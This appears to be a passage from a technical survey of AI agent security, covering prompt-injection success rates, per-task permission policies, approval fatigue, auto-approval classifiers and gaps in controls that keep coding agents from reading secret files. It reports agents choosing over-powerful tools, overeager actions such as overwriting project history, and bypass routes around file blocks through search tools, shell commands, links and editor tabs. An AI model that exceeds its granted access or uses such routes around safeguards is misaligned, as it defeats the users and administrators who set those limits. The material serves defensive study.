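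There is less public evidence about OpenAI's models. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that the model scored 99.99% on OpenAI's instruction-hierarchy test. The 97.13% figure is for instructions in outside content and comes from a blog's analysis of OpenAI's system card. These figures and Anthropic's come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the two companies. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* includes attacks that worked on leading models from every provider, but PromptArmor sells security services and has an interest in showing that the problem persists.

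### What 0.1% means over many attempts

A failure rate of 0.1% sounds negligible, but attackers can try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each attack attempt independently has a 0.1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 9.5% after 100 attempts, about 50% after 693, and 63% after 1,000. An attacker could make 1,000 attempts by sending one email to 1,000 people whose AI agents read their mail.

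Estimates that assume attempts are independent can be too high or too low. They can be too high because some tasks are more vulnerable than others. Suppose that attacks always succeed on one task in 1,000 and never on the rest. An attacker who picks a task at random has a 0.1% chance of succeeding on the first attempt, and still only a 0.1% chance of having succeeded after 1,000 attempts at that task. More generally, for a given average success rate, differences between tasks reduce the chance that repeated attempts at one task will succeed.

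Published results fit this pattern. For Opus 4.7, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 9.5% if attempts were independent, but Anthropic measured 5–6%. The gap was larger for Claude Opus 4.6 when it operated a computer through its screen, according to system card figures reported by VentureBeat. Without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would pass 99% after 24 attempts, but it had reached only 78.6% by the 200th. Attacks succeeded early in some situations and failed repeatedly in others, so the slower growth offers less protection if the attacker can choose the situation.

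Attackers can improve by learning from their attempts. When Nasr and colleagues trained an attacker against Data Sentinel, almost all of its first attempts failed. It then found a few that partly worked and improved quickly from there, so its early success rate would have been a poor guide to its final one.

The outcomes are also correlated when the same message goes to many copies of one model. Most messages may fail everywhere, while a rare one works on nearly every agent that reads it. Successes could average one per 1,000 inboxes but would come in large batches. But repeated failures give defenders a chance to notice an attack. David C recommends logging failed tool calls for this reason, since an attacker will probably need several tries. The 63% figure is best read as an illustration of how small risks accumulate, not a forecast.

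Auto mode blocked all 1,100 attempts in the browser test, but even if those attempts were independent, its true failure rate could be as high as about 0.27%, at a 95% confidence level. The test also didn't measure how auto mode handles the kinds of attack it left out.

### When the instruction comes from the user

All these tests measure whether a model obeys text from the wrong source. Claude failed in a different way in Anthropic's phishing exercise of February 2026, when it completed the unwanted disclosure on behalf of a deceived employee in 24 of 25 runs.

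Even a model that separated instructions from data perfectly would have done no better, because the harmful instruction was in the user's message, where a model should look for instructions. Anthropic says a human contractor would have done the same with that script. Asking Claude to be more suspicious of its user might have helped, but a model can't refuse every unusual request from a programmer and remain useful.

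After the exercise, staff posted the working prompt in Slack, the company's chat service, to discuss it. Someone pointed out that some internal agents read Slack, so the prompt could now reach them. The staff added a distinctive string to the thread so that they would notice if an agent picked up the prompt. The prompt had started as a user's instruction, and posting it in Slack had made it a possible indirect injection.

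### Whether better models will be enough

Some people at AI companies see rapid progress against prompt injection. In July 2026 Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, called Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet" (quoted in Willison, 2026). The contest attacks give some reason for optimism, since their success rate within 15 attempts fell from 6.5% for Claude Fable 5 to 1.0% for Fable 5.1. If that trend continues, successful injections may become rarer than the human mistakes that companies already tolerate. Models can also judge things that a fixed check cannot, such as whether an email to a customer reveals too much.

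In practice, soft limits can also be layered so that one catches what another misses, and in the browser test the layers stopped every attack. An attack on auto mode has to get past both a detector that reads incoming text and a classifier that reviews outgoing actions. If the two failed independently and each missed 1% of attacks, only one attack in 10,000 would get past both.

An attacker can look for text that defeats both layers. In the coding test, detectors cut the attacker's success rate against Opus 5 from 91% of attempts to 18%, but the attacker succeeded at least once in every scenario. Newer models are also not always more resistant. Without detectors, the trained attacker succeeded more often against Opus 5, the model that Cherny praised, than against the older Fable 5. Claude Sonnet 5 resisted it better than either.

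*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* conjectures that persistent attackers will always evade defences that rely on a model to separate instructions from data. It cites cases where persistent attackers got past delimiters in language models and adaptive attacks defeated injection detectors, along with a similar record from earlier work on image classifiers. This evidence is a good reason to doubt such defences, but the conjecture is unproven, and a future kind of model might separate instructions from data by design.

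A model's robustness score covers only the attacks in the test. Opus 5 scored 0.4% against one set of attacks and 91% against another, and neither score is an upper limit on how often a new attack will succeed. Encryption and sandboxes are imperfect too, but their weaknesses are easier to measure or fix. A thief might guess an encryption key on the first try, but cryptographers can calculate the chance of that, and the result holds for every attacker with a stated amount of computing power, even one using an unknown method. When engineers find a bug in a sandbox, they can usually locate the faulty code and repair it.

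An average failure rate is the wrong measure for secrets such as signing keys, because one successful attack is enough to compromise them. Anthropic says that protection in the model "will never be 100% effective" and uses it alongside limits on the environment. David C suggests that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

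## Deciding what a task needs: permissions, policies and approval prompts

Least privilege requires someone to decide what access a task needs before the program requests it. An agent's user describes the task in a sentence, which often doesn't specify that access because the user doesn't know what the task will need.

Agents don't reliably limit themselves to the access a task needs. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test with 544 scenarios in which a less powerful tool would have been enough. Six of the 11 agents tested chose a more powerful one in over 30% of cases.

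### Rebooking a flight

Suppose a user tells an assistant, "Find my flight confirmation and rebook it." The assistant can use the user's mail, calendar, browser and saved payment card. A cautious policy for this request could easily stop the assistant from finishing:

| What the agent may need to do | A narrow rule | How the rule can break the task |
|---|---|---|
| Find the confirmation | Search only for mail from the airline | A travel agency sent the confirmation |
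| Choose a new date | No access to the calendar | The user never gave a date |
| Log in to the airline's site | Read no other mail | The site emails a login code from a different address |
| Change the flight | Change only the existing booking | The airline requires a new booking |
| Pay the fare difference | No payments | Every remaining flight costs more |

The same policy would stop the agent from deleting or forwarding mail, and from paying anyone other than the airline. These restrictions would block many attacks without inconveniencing the user. But if the policy's author loosens every rule in the table to avoid blocking something the task needs, the agent can read all the user's mail, open the calendar and spend money, which is close to having no policy.

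Some rules also can't be written before the task starts. A rule that limits the agent to one booking needs the booking number, which the agent has to read in an email from outside. A message from a travel agency might also send the agent to a new website, whether the message is genuine or forged. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) treats it as a basic difficulty that honest and malicious reasons for more access reach the agent through the same channel.

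A list of permitted tools is only part of a policy. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) also includes whether the current step needs the tool, which recipient or amount the call may contain, how much of the result goes back to the model, and how much authority a helper agent receives. Common software for building agents, including LangChain, LlamaIndex and Stripe's agent toolkit, lets developers choose the tools but by default doesn't check the values in each call, according to *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026). An agent with permission to pay an airline could use the same tool to pay someone else.

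### The semantic gap

People state policies in terms such as "do not share sensitive data". A reference monitor can check a file's path or an email's address, but it cannot test whether data is sensitive. The difference between the policies people state and the rules a monitor can check is called the semantic gap.

An employer might replace the rule "do not share sensitive data" with "send email only to company addresses". The new rule would stop an employee's agent from sending a contract to the company's outside lawyers, but allow it to send everyone's salaries to the whole staff.

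*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* attributes part of the gap to missing layers. On an ordinary computer, the operating system controls which files a browser may write, and the browser controls which cookies it sends to each website. Each decision happens at the layer that has the necessary information. An agent turns a sentence into tool calls with no layer in between that represents what the user meant.

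*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) includes a sample policy that illustrates the problem. The user, Alice, asks the agent to answer any urgent work emails. The policy lets the agent send mail only from Alice, only to addresses at her company, and only if the subject line contains the word "urgent". This would block a reply to an email with the subject "Server down", but allow a message that leaked a secret to the wrong colleague if its subject line contained "urgent".

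Claude Code required approval for many commands that could send data out, but its rules once mistakenly allowed "ping", a command for testing a connection, to run without it. An instruction hidden in a code file could have made Claude Code leak secrets through that command.

### Policies written for one task

Tsai and Bagdasarian, at Google, built a system called Conseca that writes a new policy for each request. A language model receives the request, descriptions of the tools, and information the developer has chosen to trust, such as the date and the names of the user's folders. It never receives the contents of emails or files. The model writes rules for each tool and gives a human-readable reason for each rule. Ordinary code then checks every action against the rules and blocks any that the rules don't allow.

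In a small trial, the researchers gave an agent 20 office tasks and averaged the results over five runs. The agent completed 14.0 tasks with no policy, 12.0 with Conseca, 12.2 with a fixed policy that banned only deletion, and none with a fixed policy that banned all changes. The researchers also planted an email asking the agent to forward messages about security vulnerabilities. Without a policy, the agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to sort mail. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except one where the user had asked the agent to do what urgent emails requested.

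That exception shows Conseca's main limit. The model writes the policy before anyone opens the mail, so the policy can't account for steps that depend on what the mail contains. In the flight task, the model would have to guess the airline or allow all of them. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes a similar approach for coding agents, a system called CapScope. A model predicts what the task needs before it reads any of the project's text, and the agent's permissions can't exceed that prediction at any point in the task.

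Progent lets the policy change during the task. A model writes the first policy from the user's request and the list of tools. Each rule names a tool and sets conditions on its arguments, and the software blocks any call that no rule allows. After a call, a model decides, without seeing the result, whether the policy needs an update. If so, the model reads the result and proposes a new policy.

Write A(P) for the set of all tool calls that policy P allows, and P′ for the proposed replacement. The software accepts P′ automatically only if

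A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

meaning that P′ allows nothing that P forbids. An SMT solver, a program that decides whether logical conditions can all hold at once, checks this by looking for a call that P′ allows and P does not. If such a call exists, the update is an expansion and needs approval.

In the flight task, the first policy might allow only a search for the confirmation. Once the agent has found it, adding the airline's booking tool would expand the policy. Restricting that tool to the one booking number would narrow the policy, so the change would take effect at once. If a forged email led the model to add permission to pay a stranger, the solver would classify that as an expansion too.

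Shi and colleagues prove that the set of allowed calls can't grow without approval. They also tested Progent on two collections of simulated attacks. On AgentDojo, which covers tasks such as banking and travel, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, and on ASB it fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many of their legitimate tasks as before.

These percentages measure how well the model (GPT-4o, now an old one) wrote policies. They don't test the proof, because in the main experiments the software approved every expansion automatically. Even without later updates, the first policy cut successful attacks on AgentDojo to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attacks succeeded. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so the reviewer would have had few to read.

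Progent can't stop an attack that uses only calls the task needs, such as text that persuades the agent to pick a worse flight from the permitted airline. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees depend on correct policies, and that hostile tool results may cause a policy update to relax the rules. The solver would detect this, but the user is protected only if the approver then rejects the change.

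### Permissions taken from services and software

Many online services already divide access into named permissions, or scopes, such as reading mail or sending it. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) uses these scopes instead of a policy written by a model. The agent submits a list of the tool calls it plans to make. An optimisation program finds the smallest set of scopes that covers them, the user approves any new scopes, and the software checks each call against the approved set.

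When Zhu and colleagues asked language models to choose the scopes instead, commercial models found the minimal set 70–83% of the time and open models 20–34%. MiniScope added 1–6% to the running time. The requests were synthetic, but they used the real permissions of ten services, including Gmail and Slack.

MiniScope finds the minimum permissions for the agent's plan, which may not be the minimum for the user's task. If an injection has already changed the plan, it will calculate the scopes that the attacker's version needs, and the user has to notice the problem. MiniScope also doesn't prevent misuse within a scope, so an agent with permission to send mail can send it to anyone.

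A task may not have a single minimum set of permissions. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that the MiniScope paper does not discuss whether its solution is unique. For example, an assistant could find a booking by reading the user's mail or by logging in to the airline account. Neither permission includes the other, so which one counts as less depends on what the user would rather keep private.

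*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) restricts MCP servers, the add-on programs that connect agents to services. Each server gets a manifest, modelled on Android's permissions, that lists the files, network addresses and secrets it may use. Software generates the manifest from the server's source code, a developer can correct it, and a separate program enforces it while the server runs. A maps server whose manifest lists only Google's address could not secretly contact any other address.

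Bühler and colleagues collected 296 popular servers and sent 96 generated manifests to the developers for review. Those who replied judged 80.9% of the manifests correct without changes. Enforcement added an average of 0.6 milliseconds. But a manifest describes the access a server needs across all its uses, so it would be the same whether a user wants to read one email or send a hundred. The researchers accept that attacks within the permitted access remain possible.

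*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, January 2026) presents SEAgent, which uses mandatory access control. As with the Bell-LaPadula rules, the policy is fixed in advance and the agent can't change it. Every agent, tool and database has fixed labels. SEAgent records how information has moved between them and checks each new action against rules about permitted paths, then allows it, blocks it or asks the user. In a smart home, for example, a rule could stop a guest's message from leading to a command that opens the front door.

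In the researchers' tests, no attack succeeded, and protected agents completed about as many tasks as unprotected ones. But the tests don't cover every risk that a hard boundary should withstand. Ji and colleagues assume that the tools come from a trusted supplier and that an agent exceeds its privileges only when outside text prompts it to. They define an attack as any action outside the minimal set the task requires, a set they call "oracle-defined" and acknowledge is often unknown in advance. SEAgent's fixed labels let it work without knowing that set, but its rules can't be tailored to one flight or one payment.

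### When a model writes the policy

A model-written policy can be wrong in the same unpredictable ways as the model's other output. Even if code enforces the rules perfectly, the model's choice of rules is still a soft limit. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* makes the same objection to these policies as it does to using a model as the reference monitor.

*Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) reports a study in which leading models left out permissions that tasks needed and also granted ones that were sensitive or never used. Telling a model to be stricter would reduce excessive grants but probably make it leave out more permissions that tasks need.

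Writing a policy is still safer than asking a model to judge every action. Conseca's model writes the policy before any untrusted text arrives, so an attacker who controls only a web page cannot influence it. A person can read the policy before the agent starts, and the rules stay the same however many times the agent retries.

This advantage disappears if the attack comes through the user's request, which both Conseca and Progent trust. A model writing a policy for the prompt in Anthropic's February phishing test could easily have allowed the theft. Progent partly addresses this with "generic" policies, which people write and which apply to every task. If a generic policy forbids sending data to unknown addresses, no model-written policy can permit it.

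*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes to go further with verified policy generation, in which software translates ordinary language into formal rules and checks the translation. Let N be the policy in ordinary language and P the formal version. The translation is correct if, for every request r in every state x that the system can reach,

N permits r in x if and only if P permits r in x.

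Nobody can yet check this condition reliably, because N may not have a definite answer. For example, the instruction "Rebook it" doesn't specify whether the agent may spend an extra £200. A second model could judge whether N and P agree, but it could make mistakes too.

The proposal divides the work into three open problems. The first is to define the terms that policies use, such as which files count as sensitive and which sites count as trusted. The second is to restrict how people and software write policies enough that we can reliably check whether the policies agree. The third is to find a way to produce P that limits how far it can differ from N and can revise P as the task changes. Until these problems are solved, engineers can verify narrower facts, such as that a policy never allows a payment above a stated amount, but the user must judge whether that amount is what they wanted.

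### Asking the user

Progent, MiniScope and SEAgent can all refer difficult decisions to a person. The protection then depends on whether that person reads the question.

According to Anthropic, users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the share at 97%. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them, so they do not approve everything.

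An experiment in the same article measured attention more directly. During a coding study, 1,053 paid testers each received one prompt whose text had been swapped for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, a loss of attention known as approval fatigue. The testers were not working on their own projects, and people may be more careful with their own files. But low stakes don't easily explain the decline, because the stakes were the same throughout.

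Progent's perfect score with human review depends on the reviewer reading every request. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, MiniScope asked for confirmation in 18% to 60% of cases, depending on the type of user, and a person asked that often might soon stop reading the requests.

Many users turn off some or all of the prompts. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule that let some shell commands run without approval. Many of those rules allowed any Python or JavaScript program, which in practice means almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off.

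A sandbox can make many prompts unnecessary. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that sandboxing cut prompts by 84% in the company's internal use, because commands could run without approval if they stayed within set limits on files and network access. This figure doesn't measure how many attacks were prevented. Fewer prompts could still improve safety indirectly, if people pay more attention to the ones that remain.

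The wording of an approval prompt also matters. Most travellers can decide whether to pay an airline £60 to change a flight, but far fewer can judge a line of shell code. Anthropic chose not to rely on users approving shell code in Claude Cowork because its typical user is not a programmer.

### Automatic approval

In auto mode, a classifier makes most of these decisions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. The agent therefore can't argue for a bad action, and a stranger's text in a tool result can't reach the classifier directly. A fast first stage flags anything doubtful, and a slower second stage reviews only the flagged actions.

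Anthropic measured two kinds of error:

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Simulated data thefts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |
| Sample | 10,000 real tool calls | 52 real actions | 1,000 generated attempts |

The 0.4% rate of wrongly blocked actions comes from ordinary use by Anthropic's employees. These errors are an inconvenience, since a blocked agent usually finds another way, and the software asks the user after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. The 17% rate of misses is the measure of danger, but it amounts to about nine out of 52 actions. Those actions were not a random sample, because Anthropic took them from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later. Even with a random sample of that size, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between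 9% and 30%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misjudged what the user had agreed to. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. This is another example of the semantic gap, and Anthropic had not found a change to the classifier's instructions that fixed the problem without drawbacks that outweighed the benefit.

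A newer version of auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with paid testers. It blocked 800 that the testers had approved and allowed only six that they had stopped. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. That comparison is weaker evidence because users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm.

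OpenAI's Codex has an automatic reviewer too. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test both products with 72 prompt injection scenarios, each run ten times. With Codex's reviewer on, attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 5.83% of the time, down from 19.03% with full access. No attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But even without auto mode, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so most of that resistance came from the models themselves.

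An automatic approver is a good replacement for a person who clicks "yes" without reading, but Anthropic concedes that it may be worse than a person who reads every command. Anthropic still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to live systems. Auto mode, as Anthropic first described it, also lets the agent read and search files without the classifier's review, because these actions can't alter anything. If the agent reads a password this way, the classifier might later stop it from sending the password to a stranger, but the password is already in the agent's context.

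## Limiting which local files a model can read

To keep a secret from the model, something has to stop the read itself.

Suppose the project in the bug fix contains a file named .env. Such files hold settings that a program loads when it starts, often including passwords and keys for online services. If the tests are failing because the program can't log in to its database, opening .env is a sensible next step for the agent, even with no attacker involved.

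### How each control handles the request

The weakest control is a sentence in the prompt or in the project's standing instructions, such as "never open .env". Anthropic says these instructions "shape what Claude tries to do" but don't change what Claude Code allows.

An ignore file lists paths that an agent's software should leave out. The idea comes from .gitignore, which lists files that the version-control program Git should not track and originally had nothing to do with secrecy. Docker's *Ignoring files* describes how the company's agent uses a separate list for secrets. By default, the agent's software omits files listed in .gitignore from folder listings and searches, but the model can still open one by name. The list for secrets is .agentsignore. If .env is on it, the software also blocks calls to read, edit or create that file. A shell command can still print the file, because the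 list doesn't apply to the shell.

An ignore file also does nothing unless the software supports it. Claude Code does not support .claudeignore files, and Anthropic tells users who have one to move its entries into deny rules.

A deny rule blocks particular tool calls. In Claude Code, a rule against reading .env stops the built-in file-reading tool from opening that file. Claude Code also applies the rule to common shell commands that it recognises as opening a file, so the command that printed .env now fails too. But Claude Code checks the text of the command before running it. If the command runs a script that opens the file, the file's name may not appear in that text. The project's own tests, for example, load .env every time they run, and a careless error message could print the password into the agent's context.

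An operating system rule applies whenever a program tries to open a restricted file, whichever command started the program. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* describes a list of paths that can't be read inside Claude Code's sandbox. The software adds the paths from the user's deny rules to this list. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, turns its ignore file into similar rules, as a staff member explained in *Clarification request*, a May 2026 thread on Cursor's forum. On macOS, the operating system blocks attempts to read ignored files. On Linux, the sandbox places an unreadable file over each ignored one, so every program inside the sandbox finds only the unreadable file.

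The script now fails, but the tests also fail because they need the password. The sandbox rule covers only programs inside the sandbox. Claude Code's built-in file reader runs outside it, so a user also needs the deny rule.

A stronger option is to leave the file out of the agent's environment. Mounting a folder makes it appear inside a separate environment, such as a virtual machine. In Claude Cowork, the virtual machine receives the folder the user selects and a settings folder, and code running there can't see the rest of the disk. Nobody has to maintain a list of forbidden files, because anything that isn't mounted is absent. This is the fail-safe default that Saltzer and Schroeder recommended. But mounting doesn't protect a secret stored among the files the agent needs. Mounting the project in the bug fix would also mount .env, unless the programmer moved that file first.

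Mounts can also limit what an agent can change. According to Anthropic, Cowork offers read-only, read-write, and read-write without deletion. A read-only mount suits a folder of old invoices that the agent only needs to summarise. The no-delete mode suits a shared folder where the agent should add and revise documents but not remove any. It may protect less than it seems to, since replacing a document's contents can lose as much as deleting it. In both modes, the model can still read everything in the mounted folder.

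The strongest control is to keep the secret in a separate system that performs the operation when the agent requests it. Anthropic does this when Claude Code runs in its cloud. The user's GitHub credential stays on Anthropic's servers and never enters the virtual machine, which holds only a short-lived credential for that session. When the agent sends code to GitHub, the request passes through a proxy that attaches the real credential.

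An agent that never receives the real credential can't leak it, but it can still misuse the service that holds it. A service that logged in to the database for the tests would let them pass without .env, but an agent under an attacker's control could send its own queries through the same service. The service therefore needs rules about which requests it will carry out. Anthropic's GitHub proxy, for example, rejects requests to delete a branch (a separate line of work in a project), and GitHub applies the project's own rules to decide which branches the session may update.

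The agent must also be unable to read the place where keys are stored. Claude Code keeps its own keys in the macOS Keychain, the system's password store, when that is available. On Linux it keeps them in a file that only the user's account can open. That protects the keys from other users of the computer but not, by itself, from an agent running under the user's account.

### Why a blocked file remains readable

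Most failures of these controls are failures of complete mediation, the principle that every access must be checked. A developer adds a check to the tool that reads files, but the agent has other tools that can read the same files. A search tool returns lines from a file, a comparison tool shows where two files differ, and a shell can start almost any program, including ones that read files. Each of these tools needs the check too, and every new tool can introduce another gap.

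In early 2026, a Cursor user reported in *cursorignore blocks file read and bash commands, but not the Grep tool* that the agent refused to open an ignored settings file but would search it and return the matching lines. Cursor staff confirmed the bug but had no date for a fix. By May, staff listed the search tool among those that always check the ignore file, which implies that Cursor had fixed the bug.

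In the thread *cursorignore sandbox behavior seems to depend on workspace being a Git repository*, Cursor staff confirmed another gap in July 2026, this one deliberate. In folders that Git doesn't manage, the sandbox doesn't apply the ignore file to shell commands. Without Git to mark where the project begins, the software might have to search an entire home folder for matching files, which would be slow. The built-in reader still blocks ignored files in these folders, so a user who tests the protection by asking the agent to open one may wrongly conclude that shell commands can't read it either.

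The user who found this gap accepted the reason for it but fairly objected that the sandbox starts without warning, and asked that Cursor stop with an error message instead. Claude Code also runs commands unprotected by default if its sandbox can't start, but it has a setting that blocks them.

Files can also enter the context without a tool call. Code editors often send the model whatever file the user has open, and a check on tool calls alone misses these files. In *Security Concern*, a Cursor user reported that the agent printed a complete key stored only in ignored files. The user asked the agent how it had obtained the key and concluded that it came from an open editor tab. A model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence, and Cursor staff didn't confirm the cause in that thread.

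A code editor can pass a model information from files the model is not supposed to read. Anthropic says that Claude Code makes a "best-effort attempt" to apply deny rules to open files and selected text that an editor shares. GitHub warns that Copilot may still receive some information from an excluded file through the editor, such as the definitions that appear when a programmer hovers over a name in the code.

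Copies of a secret may also exist outside files. Operating systems pass settings to programs as environment variables, and a password in .env often ends up in one. *Codex CLI Filesystem Security*, a third-party guide from April 2026, describes a filter in Codex that removes variables whose names contain "KEY", "SECRET" or "TOKEN" before a command starts. A password in a variable whose name contains none of these words would get past that part of the filter.

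### Paths, patterns and links

File rules normally identify a file by its path, but several paths can lead to the same file. For example, a path may go up a folder and down again. Docker's file tools convert each path to a standard form before comparing it with the ignore list, so the spelling doesn't matter. Docker also generates permission rules from the same list, but those compare the text exactly as the model wrote it, and Docker warns that an alternative spelling can bypass these rules.

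A symbolic link is a small entry on the disk that points to another file or folder. Opening the link opens its target. If a project folder contains a link to the user's private key, a check that looks only at the link's location would treat the key as part of the project. Claude Code therefore checks both locations. Write p for the path that the model requested, r(p) for the file it leads to, A for the paths that an allow rule covers and D for the paths that a deny rule covers. Then

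- the allow rule applies only if p ∈ A and r(p) ∈ A;
- the deny rule applies if p ∈ D or r(p) ∈ D.

The link to the private key fails the first test because its target is outside the project. If the user has also denied access to the folder of keys, the link meets the second condition too. Someone could change a link between the check and the read, so when Claude Code opens the file, it confirms that the path still leads to the approved location. Anthropic likewise advises that software handling mounts in Cowork must follow links before it decides whether a path is allowed. GitHub's content exclusion, by contrast, doesn't apply to symbolic links, according to its documentation from August 2026.

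Users also write patterns that cover the wrong files. In Claude Code's deny rules, a path that begins with a single slash starts from a folder associated with the settings file, while in the sandbox's settings it starts from the top of the disk. So a deny rule for "/secrets" in a user's personal settings doesn't protect a folder of that name in the project.

A pattern such as "every file ending in .env" may require the software to find all the matches before the sandbox starts. Codex does this search in advance on Linux and Windows, and OpenAI's *Permissions* describes a setting that limits how many folders deep it goes. The search misses any matching file below that depth. Searching deeper finds more secrets but can delay the start.

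Even a perfect search for file names doesn't check what the files contain. If a programmer copies the database password into config.yaml, a rule against reading .env files won't protect the copy.

### What the vendors promise

The vendors' own documentation is fairly frank about most of these gaps:

| Control | What the vendor says it does | Gaps in the vendor's documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Docker's .agentsignore | Hides listed files and refuses to read or change them | Shell commands and other tools that open files themselves |
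| Cursor's .cursorignore | Blocks the agent from ignored files | Terminal commands and MCP tools |
| GitHub's content exclusion | Stops Copilot from using excluded files as context | Symbolic links, projects on remote disks, indirect information from the editor |
| Claude Code's deny rules | Block the built-in file tools and recognised shell commands | Scripts and other programs that open files themselves |
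| Codex's deny-read rules | Block matching files even inside a readable folder | Matches below the search depth on some systems |

Docker gives the clearest warning, describing the ignore file as a strong default but "not as a boundary against an agent actively trying to reach" the listed files. For a real boundary, Docker recommends restricting the shell or running the agent in a sandbox.

Cursor's security page once promised only a "best effort" to keep ignored files out of requests. In *Excluding files from AI*, a post on the company's forum, Kellermann asked whether this meant there was no guarantee, and wrote that this would rule the product out for their company. Cursor staff confirmed that there was no guarantee. A 2025 version of Cursor's *Ignore files* attributed this to "LLM unpredictability", which is only part of the reason. Unpredictability affects whether the model will try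 another route to an ignored file, but the route exists because the software doesn't check it.

The current version of Cursor's help page *Ignore files* warns that terminal commands and MCP tools may still read ignored files. A staff member acknowledged in the June 2026 thread *Documentation feedback* that this understates the protection for commands that run in the sandbox. The page may also overstate protection where it says that Cursor keeps files listed in .gitignore out of the AI's context too. In *Cursor does not ignore files in .gitignore*, staff had called it a known issue that this list applied only to indexing, which prepares a project for searching, and not to the agent's file reader. Users noticed at the time that the documentation didn't match this behavior, so the current wording alone doesn't show that Cursor has fixed the issue.

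Administrators of a project or company can mark files that GitHub Copilot should not use. In August 2026, GitHub's *Configuring content exclusion for your repository* still listed Copilot CLI and the agent mode in code editors as unsupported. An agent could therefore read a file that was excluded from Copilot's ordinary suggestions in the same editor. In September, GitHub's *Content exclusions generally available in Copilot app and CLI* (2026) extended the exclusions to the app and the command-line tool for business customers. The announcement does not cover agent mode in code editors or whether a program started from the shell can still open an excluded file.

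Codex enforces its rules more strongly, because its sandbox applies them to the commands the agent runs. OpenAI tells users that they are trusting "enforced limits" as well as the agent's intentions, which is fair as long as someone has written the right rule and the sandbox is on. According to *Codex CLI Filesystem Security*, a user who selects full access bypasses their own deny-read rules, and an MCP server outside the sandbox could read a denied file for the agent. If an administrator imposes a list of unreadable files, Codex no longer permits full-access mode.

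In Claude Code, who can remove a limit depends on where an administrator sets it. The University of Vermont tells its staff and students that users can't override a deny rule set by the university. They can, however, widen what the sandbox may read, because an exception in the sandbox's rules takes precedence over a prohibition. Anthropic provides a setting that accepts only the administrator's exceptions. On a personal computer without managed settings or a company login, an add-on that the user installs can approve a call that a deny rule would refuse.

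### Why coding tools read widely and write narrowly

All these rules have to restrict read access that is broad by default. The sandboxes in Claude Code, Codex and Cursor let programs read most of the disk but write only to the project and a temporary folder. The code editor Zed also restricts its agent's writing and network access by default.

Coding tools let agents read files freely because programming involves a lot of reading. To fix one test, an agent may need the source code, the libraries it uses and the settings of the build tools, and some of these are outside the project folder. Reading these files can't damage them. When Anthropic launched Claude Code, the tool allowed reads without approval but asked before writes, shell commands and network access. Requiring approval for every read would have added many more of the prompts that users were already learning to ignore.

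The default relies on network limits to stop secrets from leaving. In Anthropic's February phishing exercise, the cloud credentials were in a part of the employee's home folder that few coding tasks would require an agent to read.

Users can choose a narrower default. An example Anthropic gives for its sandbox blocks the whole home folder except the current project. An OpenAI example allows only the project and the minimum system files that common programming tools need. A newer setting in Claude Code blocks the built-in file tools from accessing anything outside the working folders, even when the user has turned off permission prompts.

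Restricting which files a model can read can also stop ordinary commands from working. Betts, Gaitonde and Haugland explain in *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* that many commands need unexpected permissions even to build or test a program, so a simple sandbox would break them. Their team at Cursor found that agents often repeated a blocked command without changing anything. Cursor now tells the agent which restriction caused the failure and sometimes recommends that it request more access. This lets the agent continue, but it can turn a hard limit back into an approval prompt. In the report about Cursor's search tool, the sandbox sometimes blocked the settings file. The agent then asked to run the command without the sandbox, and once the user approved, it could read the file.

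Hiding individual files also takes time. Betts and colleagues say that finding and covering ignored files is the slowest part of their Linux sandbox. The user in *Documentation feedback* reported waiting several minutes for a trivial command in a project with tens of thousands of files, and blamed a single pattern in the ignore file. Cursor staff couldn't reproduce the problem. The user then built a test project with several hundred thousand empty files, where the command still took between 15 seconds and almost a minute. The test showed no clear link to the pattern, so the cause of the delay remained uncertain.

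A programmer can get much of the benefit by blocking only the few folders that hold private keys and cloud credentials, which a bug fix seldom needs, and leaving the rest of the disk readable. The .env file is harder to block because the tests need it. If the password in it opens only a test database of invented records, the agent can read the file and run the tests, and a leak would expose very little.

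## Limiting what a model can read in connected accounts, document stores and websites

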